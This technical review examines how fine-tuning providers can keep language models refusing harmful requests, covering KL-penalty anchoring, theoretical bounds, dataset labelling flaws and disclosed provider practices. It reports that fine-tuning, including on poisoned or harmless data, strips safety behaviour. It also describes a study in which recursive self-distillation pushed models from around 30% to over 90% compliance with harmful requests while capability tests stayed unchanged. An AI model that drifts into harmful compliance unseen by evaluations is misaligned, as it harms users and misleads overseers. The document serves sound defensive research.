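Training a model to refuse harmful requests needn't make it refuse many harmless ones. ThinkSafe also trains on the model's ordinary answers to harmless prompts, and Qwen3 8B's refusals of harmless requests on XSTest rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%. In a variant tested on the smallest Qwen3 model, Lee and colleagues replaced cross-entropy on the harmless prompts with KL(reference, tuned). The safety score, where lower is better, improved from 29.65% to 26.4%, and average accuracy on reasoning tests rose from 43.97% to 45.5%. This suggests that a provider could train the tuned model to match the reference model where the reference behaves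 well, and train on corrected answers where it does not.

The wording of the corrected answers may affect how long the model's safe behavior lasts. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) compared fixed refusals with safe answers that discuss the particular request. Models learned the fixed refusals within about 100 steps but lost them more easily in later training. After safety training, Mistral 7B gave harmful answers to 23.9% of harmful requests when trained on fixed refusals and 10.5% when trained on specific answers. Further fine-tuning on harmless data raised these rates to 86.5% and 70.1%, so neither kind of training lasted well.

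A model's own answers can be generic. Zhang and colleagues found that half of Llama 3's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". GR-SAP's revised answers could be just as uniform, since its instruction requires only a refusal. This uniformity would matter more if a customer later trained the model without these examples than while they stay in the training mix.

### How safe answers can increase harm

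Mixing in BeaverTails raised Llama 3's harmful score from 6.28% to 31.60%, even though Fang and colleagues had removed every answer labelled unsafe. They blame noisy, low-quality data, but how the dataset was made suggests a more specific explanation.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, had Alpaca 7B, an early model with weak safety behaviour, answer questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. Annotators labelled a question-answer pair safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Safe answers did not have to be refusals, and few were. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, audited three safety datasets, including BeaverTails, and found that stock refusal phrases opened at most 5.1% of the answers labelled safe.

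BeaverTails therefore consists largely of provocative questions with direct answers that happened to do no harm. For example, a vague or useless reply to a question about theft could count as safe. Training on such pairs with cross-entropy teaches a model to start answering instead of refusing, and a model more capable than Alpaca may then give useful details. Some harmful answers probably remained in the data too, because annotators agreed on the safety label only 81.68% of the time. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but the scores are consistent with it. Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral scored between 31.6% and 43.4% after training with BeaverTails, although their scores without it ranged from 6.28% to 45.54%.

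Labels in other public datasets can mislead in a similar way. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, examined conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset that annotators had chosen as the less harmful of two. The model declined for safety reasons or explained the harm in only 11.8% of them. Another 43.7% were harmful, and in the rest the model failed to give a useful answer.

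The questions in BeaverTails can still make good anchors. Yi and colleagues took SafeGrad's harmful requests from an enriched version of the dataset, but SafeGrad uses the reference model's probabilities as targets, so it never trains the model to imitate Alpaca. The enriched version also has better answers. *Representation Noising* (2024) created it by pairing the unsafe questions with new answers from Llama 2 7B Chat and using a classifier to check that the answers were safe. When Yi and colleagues interleaved these examples with poisoned data, the average harmful score fell by more than half, even without a KL penalty. The models and task data differ from those in Fang and colleagues' experiments, but the contrast suggests that the original answers are the problem, not the questions.

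A KL penalty would not completely remove the problem if a provider still compared the two models on Alpaca's answers, because even a safe reference model is less likely to refuse once an answer has begun to comply. It is better to have the reference model write new answers and to check them.

### When the reference model changes

Self-written answers can also become less safe if the model that writes them keeps changing. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) showed this in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, using 20 harmful prompts that Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B initially refused or answered safely. In self-distillation, one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher is given the prompt with an added cue, and the student is trained to match the teacher's token probabilities without the cue. In the recursive version, the updated student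 becomes the teacher for the next step, and new answers replace the old ones.

Cues such as "Excellent" and "I like Owls" did not make the original models more likely to comply with harmful requests when added to a prompt. But after recursive training with "Excellent" on answers written by the teacher, compliance on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4. The increase was smaller but still large when the student wrote the answers. Accuracy on mathematics and instruction-following tests did not fall, so those tests would not have revealed the change. The compliance figures are close to the worst case, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported the training stage with the highest harmfulness on validation questions, after excluding models that produced nonsense.

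This procedure differs from ordinary anchoring in two ways, which are easiest to see in the penalties for a prompt x:

Ordinary anchoring: KL(p_ref(·|x), p_tuned(·|x))

Recursive self-distillation: KL(p_n(·|x, cue), p_tuned(·|x))

Here p_n is the model after n updates. With a cue, the teacher and student differ from the start, so the penalty changes the model instead of only pulling it back. Updating the teacher then moves the target, and small changes can accumulate.

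Suppose a model complies with a request 5% of the time, and the cue always multiplies the odds of compliance by 1.5. A frozen teacher with the cue would comply 7.3% of the time, and matching it could not raise the student's rate above that. If the student matched the teacher perfectly and then replaced it in each round, compliance would reach 29% after five rounds and 75% after ten. The real process must be more complicated, since the cues did not increase compliance at first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found the largest changes in the first few tokens of the answer and suggest that the cue shifts the probabilities of these tokens slightly in each round. They don't know why the shifts lead towards compliance.

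Their control experiments matter most for anchoring. When they froze the teacher at the original model, compliance did not rise, even though the teacher still saw the cue. Ordinary training on the same initial safe answers slightly reduced compliance. They ran these controls only with "Excellent" and answers from the teacher, but the results suggest that the danger came from repeatedly replacing the teacher, not from self-written answers in themselves.

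A cue can even be useful with a frozen teacher. GR-SAP and ThinkSafe both use an instruction to refuse as the cue. The model being trained learns to behave as the original would with that instruction, and the change cannot compound because the original stays fixed. The content of the cue still matters, so a provider should check what the frozen model writes with it.

The study does not test a KL penalty during customer fine-tuning, but it gives a reason to be careful when customers train the same model several times. In that case, the customer's data can change the model even without a cue. If the provider adopts each new version as the reference model, as Guo, Wu and Yiu did, the next penalty will preserve any damage that has already occurred. It is safer to keep the original model as the reference throughout and generate the anchor answers from it once, instead of generating new ones from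 each version.

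## What theory says about prompts outside the anchor set

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, a single harmful request was enough to preserve most refusals, and Yi and colleagues needed only ten. But tests cover only the requests that researchers think to include, while a mathematical bound could in principle cover the rest. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) proved two bounds for training with a safety penalty, one on the loss of safety and one on the loss of performance on the customer's task.

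### The safety gap

Their starting point is a constrained problem. Training minimises the task loss, subject to a limit on the average loss over a set of safety examples:

average over anchor prompts x and their answers y of −log p_θ(y|x) ≤ ε

They then replace the limit with a penalty on the same average, weighted by λ, so λ has the same role as β in the anchored training objective.

The bounds involve two distributions of prompts. D_safe covers all the requests on which the provider wants safe behaviour, and D_anchor covers the prompts used for the penalty. Each has its own answers, with probabilities q_safe(y|x) and q_anchor(y|x). The safety gap is the tuned model's average loss on D_safe minus the lowest loss that any model could achieve there. By the identity that links cross-entropy to KL divergence, this equals

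G_safe = average over x from D_safe of KL(q_safe(·|x), p_θ(·|x))

If the provider aims to preserve the reference model's behaviour, q_safe is p_ref. The safety gap then measures how far the tuned model has moved from the reference model on all safety-relevant requests, including those that were never anchors.

### Theorem 1: how large the gap can be

Theorem 1 bounds the gap for any solution of the penalised problem by a sum of four terms, each multiplied by a constant:

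- 1/λ, which shrinks as the penalty gets stronger
- the total variation distance between D_anchor and D_safe
- the average total variation distance between q_anchor and q_safe
- the average KL divergence between q_safe and q_anchor

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when no outcome has a nonzero probability in both.

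The proof splits the gap into three differences. The first compares the tuned model's loss on the safety prompts with its loss on the anchors. If no single loss exceeds a constant C, this difference is at most C times the mismatch between the two sets of prompts and answers. The second compares the tuned model's loss on the anchors with the lowest possible loss there. The tuned model minimises the total objective, so it does at least as well as a model that reproduces the anchor answers perfectly. The excess loss on the anchors is therefore at most the difference between the two models' task losses, divided by λ. The third difference, between the lowest possible losses on the two sets, again depends only on the mismatch. With the constants from the proof, the bound is

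G_safe ≤ 2C/λ + 4C × TV(prompts) + 4C × TV(answers) + KL(answers)

The constant C is large. The printed assumption is that log p_θ(y|x) never exceeds C, which is trivially true because a log-probability is never positive. The proof requires that the absolute value of the log-probability never exceed C, which limits how improbable any answer can be. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000¹⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, and at least one must have a probability of 32,000⁻¹⁰⁰ or less, so C is at least 1,037. The gap can't exceed C, so with these constants the first term alone makes the bound useless whenever λ is below 2. Kaczér and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in their main setting.

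The second step of the proof gives something more useful if we keep the actual task losses. When the reference model supplies the anchor answers,

average KL on the anchors ≤ (reduction in task loss)/λ

This bound holds whenever the total loss is no higher than at the start of training, even if training hasn't reached an optimal solution. In the two-prompt example from the first section, the task loss fell by 0.033 and the penalty weight was 0.5. With both prompts as anchors, the average divergence is at most 0.066, so the divergence on the harmful request is at most 0.132. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so the probability of refusing that request can fall by at most 0.26. These guarantees apply only to the anchor prompts.

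### Theorem 2: what the task loses

The second bound concerns the task gap, G_task, which is the tuned model's excess loss on the customer's data:

G_task ≤ λ × Σ D_anchor(x) × KL(q_anchor(·|x), q_task(·|x))

The sum includes only prompts that appear in both the anchor set and the task data. The task gap is at most 0.1 if one anchor in ten is also a task prompt, the divergence between that prompt's two sets of answers is 2, and λ is 0.5. If no prompts are shared, the gap is zero no matter how strong the penalty is.

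To prove this, Chen and colleagues compare the tuned model with a hypothetical one that gives the customer's answers on every task prompt and the anchor answers on every other prompt. The hypothetical model falls short on anchor prompts only when they are also task prompts. The tuned model's total objective can't be higher than the hypothetical model's, which gives the bound.

The result is consistent with Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, in which examples from outside the customer's file interfered less with learning than a penalty on the file itself. But the proof assumes that a single set of weights can produce both kinds of answer exactly, which amounts to fitting each prompt independently. In a real model, an anchor can slow learning on a task prompt that resembles it. And when the shared prompts are harmful requests from a poisoned file, the provider wants a higher task loss.

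### Mismatched prompts and mismatched answers

Fang and colleagues use Theorem 1 to justify GR-SAP's self-written safety data. They first split the divergence between the original safety data and this synthetic data in two:

KL(original data, synthetic data) = KL(D_safe, D_anchor) + average over x from D_safe of KL(q_safe(·|x), p_ref(·|x))

Fang and colleagues call the first part query shift and the second the alignment residual. The equation holds because the probability of a prompt-answer pair is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the answer given the prompt, so the logarithm of the ratio splits into a sum. They then use Pinsker's inequality to show that small divergences imply small total variation distances, and conclude that synthetic data close to the original data keeps the safety gap small.

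The split is exact, but it is hard to apply to the data Fang and colleagues train on. KL(D_safe, D_anchor) is infinite if the original data contains even one prompt that has zero probability under the synthetic distribution, and GR-SAP's filters remove some kinds of prompt entirely. The similarity scores they report don't show that the divergence is small, because they measure closeness in meaning, which doesn't imply a small KL divergence between the prompt distributions. The equation also assumes that every answer comes from the unmodified reference model, whereas GR-SAP rewrites the unsafe ones.

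### Eight anchors out of 10,000

Suppose users might send 10,000 different harmful requests, all equally likely, and the provider picks eight as anchors. D_safe gives each request a probability of 0.0001, and D_anchor gives each of the eight a probability of 0.125. The total variation distance is

½ × [8 × (0.125 − 0.0001) + 9,992 × 0.0001] = 0.9992

This is almost the maximum. The prompt term in Theorem 1 is then about 4C, although the gap can never exceed C. To bring that term below C, the provider would have to anchor more than 7,500 of the 10,000 requests. The divergence version is no better, because KL(D_safe, D_anchor) is infinite. The KL divergence in the opposite direction is log(10,000/8), or 7.13, so Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 1.89 on the distance, which is never above 1 anyway.

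Yet eight anchors kept harmful scores low in Lu and colleagues' experiments. This is consistent with the bound, which gives only a worst-case limit. The bound does not account for similarity between prompts, so a harmful request and the same request with a comma added count as unrelated, just as a harmful request and a recipe do.

The safety gap is an average, so even a small one could leave some requests unprotected. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in *Beyond Average Safety* that a low average loss of safety can coexist with severe losses on some prompts. For example, if the average divergence is 0.02, nearly 4% of requests could have a divergence above 0.5. Their remedy limits the fraction of safety examples on which safety worsens by more than a set amount. In their experiments, they apply this limit to 5,000 examples from BeaverTails and test on 700 other prompts from the same collection.

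### Why anchors work anyway

A model with a separate set of weights for each prompt would need no anchors, because fine-tuning it on mathematics would not change its answers to harmful requests. Real models share weights across prompts, and this sharing causes both the damage to safety and the carry-over from anchors to other prompts. Theorem 1 doesn't use this sharing. It covers every solution of the penalised problem, including one that matches the reference model on eight anchors and complies with all other requests. Actual training starts at the reference model and moves in small steps, so it may never get near such a solution.

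*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on excessive refusals, gives a formula for how one small step affects other prompts. After a step on prompt x with answer y, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) approximates the change in the log-probabilities at another prompt x′ as

−η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

Here η is the step size, and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at x. K, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much the logits at the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. For a KL penalty, G is p_tuned − p_ref, so a step that corrects the anchor also corrects x′ in proportion to K. If K is zero for any two different prompts, each prompt is fitted independently.

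A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Let each prompt be a vector of length 1, and let the model's response to it be the dot product of that vector with the weights. A task prompt has a dot product of 0.3 with an anchor and also with a second harmful request. Fine-tuning makes the smallest weight change that moves the response to the task prompt by 1. Without the anchor, the response to the second request moves by 0.30. If training also has to keep the response to the anchor fixed, it moves by

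0.3 × (1 − s)/(1 − 0.3²)

where s is the dot product of the anchor and the second request. The movement is 0.03 if s is 0.9 and 0.16 if s is 0.5. If s is 0, it is 0.33, slightly worse than with no anchor, because the weights have to move further to learn the task. The anchor and the second request are different prompts in all three cases, so their total variation distance is always 1.

Some evidence suggests that harmful requests resemble the first case. Lee and colleagues estimated one internal direction from one set of prompts and found that refusals of entirely different prompts also depended on it. Zhang, He and colleagues found that the gradients from one refusal overlap with those from many, which also suggests strong sharing.

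### Testing the bounds with a general instruction set

Chen and colleagues tested their theory on Llama 2 7B. They trained the base model on Orca, a collection of general instructions with answers from GPT-4, and treated Orca as the original safety data. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA, using either Orca or a substitute dataset to compute the penalty.

Two of the substitutes used the same Alpaca prompts but different answers, one set from GPT-4 and the other from the older text-davinci-003. The GPT-4 version gave a smaller safety gap at every penalty weight above zero, and Orca gave the smallest. Because the two Alpaca versions differed only in their answers, comparing them supports the theorem's claim that the source of the answers matters.

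To test Theorem 2, they kept Orca for the penalty, varied λ from 0.1 to 0.9, and changed the task. The task gap was smallest for a set of requests to modify code and larger for Alpaca, which they attribute to Alpaca's greater overlap with Orca. However, the theorem counts only identical prompts as overlap, and Alpaca and Orca presumably share few. The experiment measures the effect of similar subjects, which is more realistic but isn't what the theorem describes. The gaps may also differ because some tasks are easier for a model to learn under any penalty.

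None of these experiments used harmful requests. Chen and colleagues measured the average loss on 20,000 Orca training examples, not how often a model refused, and that average can barely change even when a model stops refusing a particular request. We can therefore infer little from these results about how well eight harmful anchors would preserve refusals of other harmful requests.

### When the safety data resembles the customer's data

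Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, studied another kind of overlap, between a customer's task data and the data that first taught the model to refuse. They trained base versions of Llama 2 on 52,000 conversations and a set of safety examples. The safety examples came from 7,774 harmful prompts in BeaverTails, with answers written by Llama 2 7B Chat. Using a model without safety training, they compared the final hidden states for these examples with those for the task data. They then took the 1,000 or 5,000 most similar examples, the same number of the least similar, or a random selection.

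They then fine-tuned each model on a task and measured harmful answers to a separate set of requests, HEx-PHI. The table gives harmful scores (%) for the two benign tasks, with no defence applied during fine-tuning.

| Model | Task | Safety examples | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 5,000 | 44.67 | 41.33 | 39.67 |
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 1,000 | 48.33 | 56.33 | 45.33 |
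| Llama 2 7B | Chat summaries | 5,000 | 39.00 | 36.67 | 35.67 |
| Llama 2 7B | Chat summaries | 1,000 | 55.00 | 48.67 | 47.67 |
| Llama 2 13B | Alpaca | 5,000 | 52.84 | 53.33 | 48.67 |
| Llama 2 13B | Alpaca | 1,000 | 56.00 | 59.33 | 50.33 |
| Llama 2 13B | Chat summaries | 5,000 | 80.33 | 76.33 | 70.00 |
| Llama 2 13B | Chat summaries | 1,000 | 85.67 | 80.00 | 77.00 |

The least similar examples gave the lowest score in every row. Random examples, rather than the most similar ones, gave the highest and therefore worst score in three of the four Alpaca rows. The order also reversed once on harmful data. The 7B model with 5,000 safety examples, after training on 100 harmful examples, scored 67.00% with the most similar safety data and 69.67% with the least similar.

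The largest gap in the table, 10.33 points, probably overstates the effect. Before fine-tuning, the 13B models with 5,000 safety examples already averaged 16.67% with the most similar data and 10.33% with the least similar, so more than half of the gap may have already existed. The 7B models started within half a point of each other, and their gaps on benign tasks were between 3 and 7 points. The number of safety examples often mattered more. With random selection, using 5,000 examples instead of 1,000 lowered the 7B model's score by 12 points after training on chat summaries.

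This agrees with Theorem 2 only broadly, in that overlap between safety data and task data causes conflict. In the theorem, the overlap raises the task loss while the penalty is active. Hsiung and colleagues' main experiment had no penalty and was no longer using the safety data, and the harm was to safety. Task performance hardly differed. The 7B models with 5,000 examples scored 50.31% on chat summaries with the most similar data and 50.09% with the least similar. Chen and colleagues write that more overlap leads to less safety, but Theorem 1 has no term for overlap.

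The kernel may explain how Hsiung and colleagues' result is compatible with the finding that refusals in the customer's own format protect best. Fine-tuning on a task changes the model's answer to a harmful request more when the request is closely tied to the task data. A similar safety example can oppose that change if it is used during fine-tuning, but not if it is used only beforehand.

Similarity probably isn't the whole explanation. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that the damage depends on the structure of the task in ways that similarity doesn't capture. It cites work that used gradients to find the harmful part of a benign dataset. Gradients also determine the kernel, whereas Hsiung and colleagues compared hidden states.

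### Bounds that allow for sharing

Several lines of theory do allow for sharing between prompts, though none yet gives a provider a usable number.

One comes from domain adaptation, the study of models trained on one kind of input and used on another. For a classifier with two possible outputs, *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) gives the classical bound:

error on new inputs ≤ error on old inputs + d(old, new) + e

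Here e is the lowest total error that a single model can achieve on both kinds of input. The distance d is twice the largest gap, for any pair of possible models, between how often the two disagree on the old inputs and how often they disagree on the new ones. It therefore depends on which models are possible. If the only possible models are one that refuses every harmful request and one that refuses none, they disagree equally often on both kinds of input, so d is zero and eight anchors would represent all 10,000 requests perfectly. If every pattern of refusals is possible, two models can agree on the eight anchors and disagree on everything else, and d is 1.998.

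Real fine-tuning is somewhere in between, and nobody has worked out where. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) adds that the last term of such bounds can't be estimated. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) notes that the usual measures of a model class's flexibility typically give meaningless bounds for networks with this many weights.

A result for a finite number of stored examples does exist, but for linear regression. Banayeeanzade, Soltanolkotabi and Rostami (2024), in *Theoretical Insights into Overparameterized Models in Multi-Task and Replay-Based Continual Learning*, consider a model with p weights that learns two tasks in turn from n examples each, and replays m examples of the first task during the second. Without noise, and with ideal weights w₁ and w₂ of equal length, the expected increase in error on the first task is

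(n/p) × [1 + m/(p − n − m − 1)] × ‖w₁ − w₂‖² − [n/(p − m)] × (1 − n/p) × ‖w₁‖²

In a model with 10,000 weights and 1,000 examples per task, where the two tasks' ideal weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, the increase is 0.1100 with no stored examples, 0.1101 with eight, and 0.125 with all 1,000. Replay makes forgetting slightly worse here for the same reason the unrelated anchor did in the calculation above. The inputs in this theory are random vectors, which are nearly at right angles when there are many weights, so keeping the response to one fixed does little for the others. Stored examples help only when the two tasks need fairly similar weights. A theorem for anchors would have to assume that harmful requests are related. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) observes that most theory of forgetting is still about linear regression.

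In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) identify a small set of internal features that refusals depend on, under 2% of the total, and penalise changes in them while a model trains on problems it generates itself. Their theorem states that if the penalty is at most ε, the average probability of refusing harmful requests changes by at most a constant times √ε. However, the penalty is averaged over one set of prompts and the refusal probability over another, and the proof treats the two sets as the same. It therefore assumes that limiting changes on the first set preserves refusals on the second, which is what a provider would want it to establish. Another step in the proof infers that activations on each prompt are similar because their overall distributions are. This doesn't follow, because two prompts could swap activations without changing the overall distribution.

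The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Liu and colleagues found the features using 1,429 prompts from three collections and tested refusals on 520 requests from a fourth. Over 500 training steps, Qwen3 4B's refusal rate fell from 99.04% to 69.85% without the penalty but stayed above 95% with it.

Fine-tuning can also limit how far the weights move, which restricts changes on every prompt at once. Chen and colleagues prove that if the weights stay within a distance r of the original weights, the safety gap grows by at most L × r, where L is the steepest rate at which the safety loss can change nearby. This method needs no anchors, but in their experiments it held back task learning more than the penalty did. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* derives a similar bound on the rate of unsafe answers but warns that the bound is not a safety certificate.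 Nobody has estimated the constant in that bound, and it can be large. When a model always picks the most likely token, its answer can also change abruptly as one logit overtakes another. Limits on internal representations have a related problem. Lu and colleagues restored harmful behaviour while keeping the representations closer to the original model's than harmless fine-tuning did.

For now, the strongest guarantee comes from testing the finished model. If it responds to 1,000 randomly chosen harmful requests and none of the responses are harmful, its true rate of harmful responses is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, whatever anchors the provider used. This bound holds only for requests drawn from the same source as the test requests.

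## What a fine-tuning provider must hold

Before the first customer's file arrives, a provider needs whatever its anchors require and a set of harmful requests for testing the finished model. The table compares the six choices of anchor. The prompt counts come from published experiments and are not proven minimums. Auxiliary models are any models other than the one being trained and the reference model.

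| Anchors | Prompts to collect | Targets | When the reference model runs | Auxiliary models | Must anyone inspect the customer's data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's task data | None for a plain KL penalty; harmful questions for PACT | The original model's token probabilities on the customer's answers | Throughout training | None for a plain KL penalty; an unaligned base model for PACT | No |
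| Curated harmful requests | 10 to 500 | The original model's probabilities or logits | Throughout training, or once beforehand | A safety classifier helps to check that the original model refuses | No |
| A single harmful request | 1, or 8 by default | One stored hidden state per request | Once beforehand | None | No |
| Harmful requests in the customer's format | 50 | Written refusals, or the original model's probabilities | Only for a KL penalty | A model that rewrites the requests | Yes, but software can do it |
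| General harmless instructions | About 5% of the size of the customer's file | Answers from a dataset or from the original model | Once beforehand, if it writes the answers | None for random selection; several misaligned models for selection by loss gap | No |
| Prompts the model writes itself | None; the model writes about 19,000 | The original model's answers, with unsafe ones rewritten | Once beforehand | A safety classifier, and a small model that filters prompts | No |

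The misaligned models are the most awkward item in the table because a provider that selects instructions as Kaczér and colleagues did has to keep the weights of several deliberately harmful models secure. A provider that selects instructions at random doesn't need these models.

### Training on data without reading it

Every method in the table trains on the customer's file, but nobody has to read the file. Lu and colleagues assume that the provider has no access to the customer's data, which in practice means that the provider chooses its anchors without looking at the file. A KL penalty on the task data is just as private, because the software computes probabilities for the customer's text, as it does in ordinary fine-tuning, without anyone having to see it.

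Anchors in the customer's format are the exception, because a person or program has to identify the format. Xiao and colleagues used GPT-4o to work common phrases from a varied file into their safety examples. No person has to read the file, but a second model receives some of the customer's wording. If another company runs that model, the wording leaves the provider's systems, so a provider that promises confidentiality should use its own model.

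### Computing and storage costs

Yi and colleagues measured SafeGrad's GPU use in GB-hours, which is GPU memory multiplied by the time it is occupied. For a run of 1,000 steps, ordinary fine-tuning took 7.32 GB-hours, SafeGrad with cross-entropy 14.43, and SafeGrad with the KL penalty 27.71. The KL version used 3.8 times as much as ordinary fine-tuning, but its total is only equivalent to filling one 80 GB GPU for 21 minutes. Yi and colleagues recommend the cross-entropy version when computing power is scarce, although it protected the model less well.

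Much of the KL version's extra cost looks avoidable. They attribute it mainly to a separate reference model, which must also process the anchors. But that model computes outputs without updating its weights, so its running time can't easily explain why the cost nearly doubled from 14.43 to 27.71. Holding a second copy of the model in memory probably accounts for much of the rest. They trained with LoRA, so they could have obtained the reference model by switching off the adapter, as Kaczér and colleagues did.

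A provider with a fixed anchor set can also avoid running the reference model during training by computing its outputs on the anchors beforehand and storing them. If SafeGrad's anchor batches contain ten examples, like its task batches, the reference model processes each of the 100 anchors about 100 times in 1,000 steps and produces the same outputs each time.

The storage depends on what the penalty compares. Suppose there are 100 anchors, each with an answer of 100 tokens, and the model is Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. At two bytes per number, the sizes are:

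| Stored output | Size |
|---|---|
| Hidden states before the first token | 0.8 MB |
| Probabilities for the first token | 26 MB |
| Hidden states at all 100 positions | 82 MB |
| Probabilities at all 100 positions | 2.6 GB |

The last figure is 100 × 100 × 128,256 × 2 bytes. Longer answers or a larger vocabulary would raise it in proportion. If fine-tuning leaves the output layer unchanged, the provider can instead store the final hidden states, which take about a thirtieth of the space. Multiplying them by that layer recovers the full distributions.

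Storing the reference model's outputs works only if the answer text is fixed in advance. If the tuned model writes new answers during training, the reference model has to process them as they appear. Storing full distributions is also a poor choice for task-data anchors, because 10,000 examples with answers of the same length would need 257 GB and the stored outputs could reveal something about the customer's text.

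SBR, the method that can work with a single harmful request, is among the methods that need the least storage and computation. Its eight stored hidden states take up 64 KB, and it adds about 7% to the computation. The increase comes from running the tuned model on the anchors at every step, so it grows with the number of anchors. Lu and colleagues report an increase of 18% to 39% with 16 or more anchors.

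Interleaving lengthens training in proportion to the amount of added data, so 5% more examples make a run about 5% longer. Fang and colleagues' self-written prompts add about 13 minutes, once per model.

### Companies that did not train the model

A provider that trained its own model can keep the original safety data and a copy of the model from before safety training. A company that adapts an open-weight model may have only the finished weights. It can use those weights as the reference model, but it has to collect harmful requests from public sources or have the model write them.

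Google tells developers that fine-tuning its open-weight Gemma models for safety requires a dataset of risky inputs paired with the desired safe outputs. A provider that uses a KL penalty needs only the inputs if the original model already refuses them.

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needs no prompts. It subtracts the weights of an unaligned model from those of the aligned one to get an "alignment direction". Yang and colleagues found that changing the weights at right angles to this direction quickly damaged safety, while changing them along it mostly did not, so AsFT penalises the part of each update at right angles to it. If a model had two weights and the alignment direction were (1, 0), the penalty on an update of (0.5, 2) would apply only to the 2. Yang and colleagues report that AsFT reduced harmful behaviour by up to 7.60% and improved task performance by 3.44%.

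AsFT requires unaligned weights instead of prompts. Developers of open-weight models often publish a base version, but not always, and a company without one can't compute the alignment direction. The difference between the base and aligned weights also reflects more than safety, because the aligned version has usually learned to follow instructions as well, as Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. Storing this difference takes much more space than storing a set of anchors. For a model with 8 billion weights, the full difference takes up 16 GB at two bytes per weight, though the company needs it only for the layers it trains.

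### What large providers disclose

The large providers' documents mostly describe checks before and after training. When a job finishes, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which categories failed.

OpenAI seems to screen uploaded files too. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on its developer forum, a customer complains that the company rejected training files as unsafe without explaining why.

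OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune a model they have already fine-tuned, so any anchors would need the original model as their reference. This issue will soon disappear because OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service and will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, with all their fine-tuned versions, on January 14, 2027.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4 and GPT-4o models, describes checks before and after training. Before training, software screens the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and fails the job if any material exceeds a set severity. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and blocks deployment if the rate of harmful answers is too high. It also evaluates the checkpoint from a paused job before the customer can deploy it. Customers can't change the thresholds. The evaluations run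 in a private workspace for each customer, and Microsoft keeps only the verdict, not the training data, which is an example of inspecting data automatically without storing it for people to read.

Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists three training settings: the number of passes through the data, the size of the adapter (the small set of added weights) and the learning rate. None controls how far the tuned model moves from the original. Customers can request an automatic evaluation afterwards, but they choose its metrics, and the guide's example measures fluency.

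Amazon comes closest to anchoring. Its cloud division, AWS, lets customers mix their own examples with some of the data Amazon used to fine-tune its Nova models, including a category called responsible AI. Outside companies can rarely interleave their examples with a provider's original data. The stated purpose in AWS's *Nova Data Mixing* is to stop the model from forgetting its general abilities.

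The share of safety data can be very small, however. A sample configuration in AWS's *受監督的微調*, the Chinese edition of its supervised fine-tuning guide, takes half of the training data from the customer. Within Amazon's half, the two responsible AI categories have weights of 1 and 0.5 out of 100, so they make up 0.75% of the whole mix. Fang and colleagues used 10% for their self-written safety data. Customers can also leave these categories out, as in the example in *Nova Data Mixing*, which combines 70% customer data with only code and mathematics from Amazon. To guard against customers who want to remove refusals, a provider must make the safety data mandatory.

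Some providers disclose that their training pulls the model towards a reference model, but not for safety. In direct preference optimisation, the customer supplies pairs of answers and marks which one is better, and training makes the better answer more likely relative to the other. OpenAI gives this method a setting called beta, between 0 and 2, that controls how strictly the model keeps to its previous behaviour. Microsoft (2024) gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.5 and says that a smaller beta lets the model drift further from the reference. Like anchoring on task data, the pull acts on the customer's own prompts. The customer decides how strong it is.

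None of these documents appears to describe a penalty on separate safety prompts, though providers may use one without disclosing it. If they don't, they depend on filtering data before training and rejecting unsafe models afterwards, so a customer with harmless data can lose a finished model because training damaged its refusals.

### Test requests to keep apart from the anchors

To measure carry-over, a provider should take its test requests from different collections than its anchors. It can't measure carry-over with the anchors themselves or reworded copies of them, and splitting one collection at random, as Lu and colleagues did with BeaverTails, is a weak test.

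To check whether the anchors protect against kinds of harm they don't cover, a provider can leave one kind out of the anchor set, fine-tune the model, and test it on that kind. With eight anchors, each for a different kind of harm, this takes eight training runs. The provider needs to do them once per model, not for each customer.

A provider needs many test requests for each kind of harm. SORRY-Bench has only about ten in each of its 44 categories. If a model answers ten randomly chosen requests safely, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If it answers 100 safely, that upper limit falls to 3%.

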